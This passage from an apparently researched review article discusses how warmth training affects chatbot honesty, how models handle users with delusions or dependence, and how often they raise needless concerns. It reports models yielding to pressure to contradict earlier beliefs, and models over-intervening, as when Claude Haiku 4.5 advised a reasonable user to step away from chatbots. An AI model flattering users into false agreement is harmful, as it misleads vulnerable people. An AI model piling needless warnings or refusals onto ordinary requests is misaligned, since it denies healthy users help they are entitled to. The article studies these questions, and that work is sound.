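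Their second experiment is more useful for developers. They built two versions of a smaller training set around the skills they were testing. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm when the user sought agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on a test of whether a model, under pressure, contradicts a belief it stated earlier. Higher scores are better.

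| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Using a warm tone throughout lowered honesty in all three models, and matching the tone to the task always gave a better result. This supports the idea that warmth makes models less accurate when developers apply it everywhere. But a person with a delusion needs warmth and firmness in the same reply, and a model does not learn to combine them from a rule that assigns one tone to each subject.

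Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy is unavoidable, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The ideal replies that clinicians wrote for OpenAI could serve as such examples. Claude Opus 4.5 was the warmest model in the long conversation with "Lee" and still challenged his delusion, so a model can do both. Warmth therefore seems to reduce accuracy by default, but developers can train against it. Neither team tested its warm models on delusions.

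### What users missed in GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and called the newer models cold, robotic and soulless, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI brought the model back for paying users after the first protests in August 2025, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

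Taking away a model can hurt people who depend on it. The same paper cites research on Replika, a companion app whose users described loss and betrayal after an update abruptly changed their chatbot's behaviour. There is also a little experimental evidence from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study. Among those who did, 15.8% of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% of people with the other versions. A chatbot that suddenly turns formal when a user becomes distressed might have a similar effect, though the trial did not test a change of manner.

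*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also tested whether the newer models showed less empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-message conversations about mental health and companionship. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a reasoning model they had included by mistake. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
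|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

All three models had almost identical empathy scores (8.73–8.83). GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but gave more advice that the grading guide reserves for professionals. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for its advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

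A language model gave all these scores on a platform owned by the first author's company, and the researchers collected no human ratings to check them. A judge that rewards sympathetic phrases could easily give every model nearly 9 for empathy. The system prompt also instructed all three models to be warm, which may have hidden the difference that users complained about.

The study used the API to test GPT-4o as it stood in August 2024 and GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the standard GPT-5. Most protesters were comparing other versions, so the study cannot show that users were wrong about ChatGPT. The fall in advice safety is also small on average, and some users would welcome a model that gives more advice instead of sending them to a doctor.

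### When the user is not ill

A model trained to notice delusions will sometimes treat a healthy person as ill. If it reacts only to the content of a belief, it may tell someone who feels guided by a spirit to see a psychiatrist, even if the belief causes no trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5 overreacted on day 3 of the scripted month, when it advised the worried remote worker to step away from chatbots even though his questions about tracking were still reasonable.

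How readily a model should raise a concern depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the user is ill, B the benefit of raising a concern with someone who is, and C the harm of raising one with someone who isn't. Raising it is worthwhile on average when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If raising a concern helps an unwell user 20 times as much as it harms a healthy one, the model should raise it once the probability that the user is unwell exceeds about 5%. Even a sensible policy would then raise concerns with many healthy users. If gentler wording halves the harm without reducing the benefit, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A question about sleep can therefore be appropriate on weak evidence, while refusing to continue the conversation needs much stronger evidence.

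One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that a reply can also do harm if it is so cold that it drives a distressed person away. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from leaving a conversation with a distressed person.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to limit unnecessary intervention. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to push back less than Haiku 4.5, and told Claude not to mistake reasonable disagreement for detachment from reality. Some users have complained about the reminders Anthropic adds to long conversations, but the company has not published how often these interrupt ordinary discussions.

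OpenAI responded to complaints about its router by stressing that each switch was temporary, and later set out to reduce unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant. It also found that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, but that finding covers sensitive topics in general and doesn't include a separate false-alarm rate for delusion or dependence.

OpenAI's benchmark scores on those two subjects do not fill the gap, because a reply can pass even if it needlessly suggests seeing a therapist. Anthropic's audit scores for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions also measure whether a model agrees too much, not whether it is too suspicious. A model could improve on all of these measures by treating a larger number of healthy people as patients.

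To measure false alarms about delusions, developers could use matched pairs of messages like those Shen and colleagues wrote and count how often a model suggests psychiatric help in reply to the ordinary message in each pair. Dependence is harder to test this way, because a lonely person and a contented one may send the same affectionate message. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know whether the person still sees friends, sleeps and goes to work.
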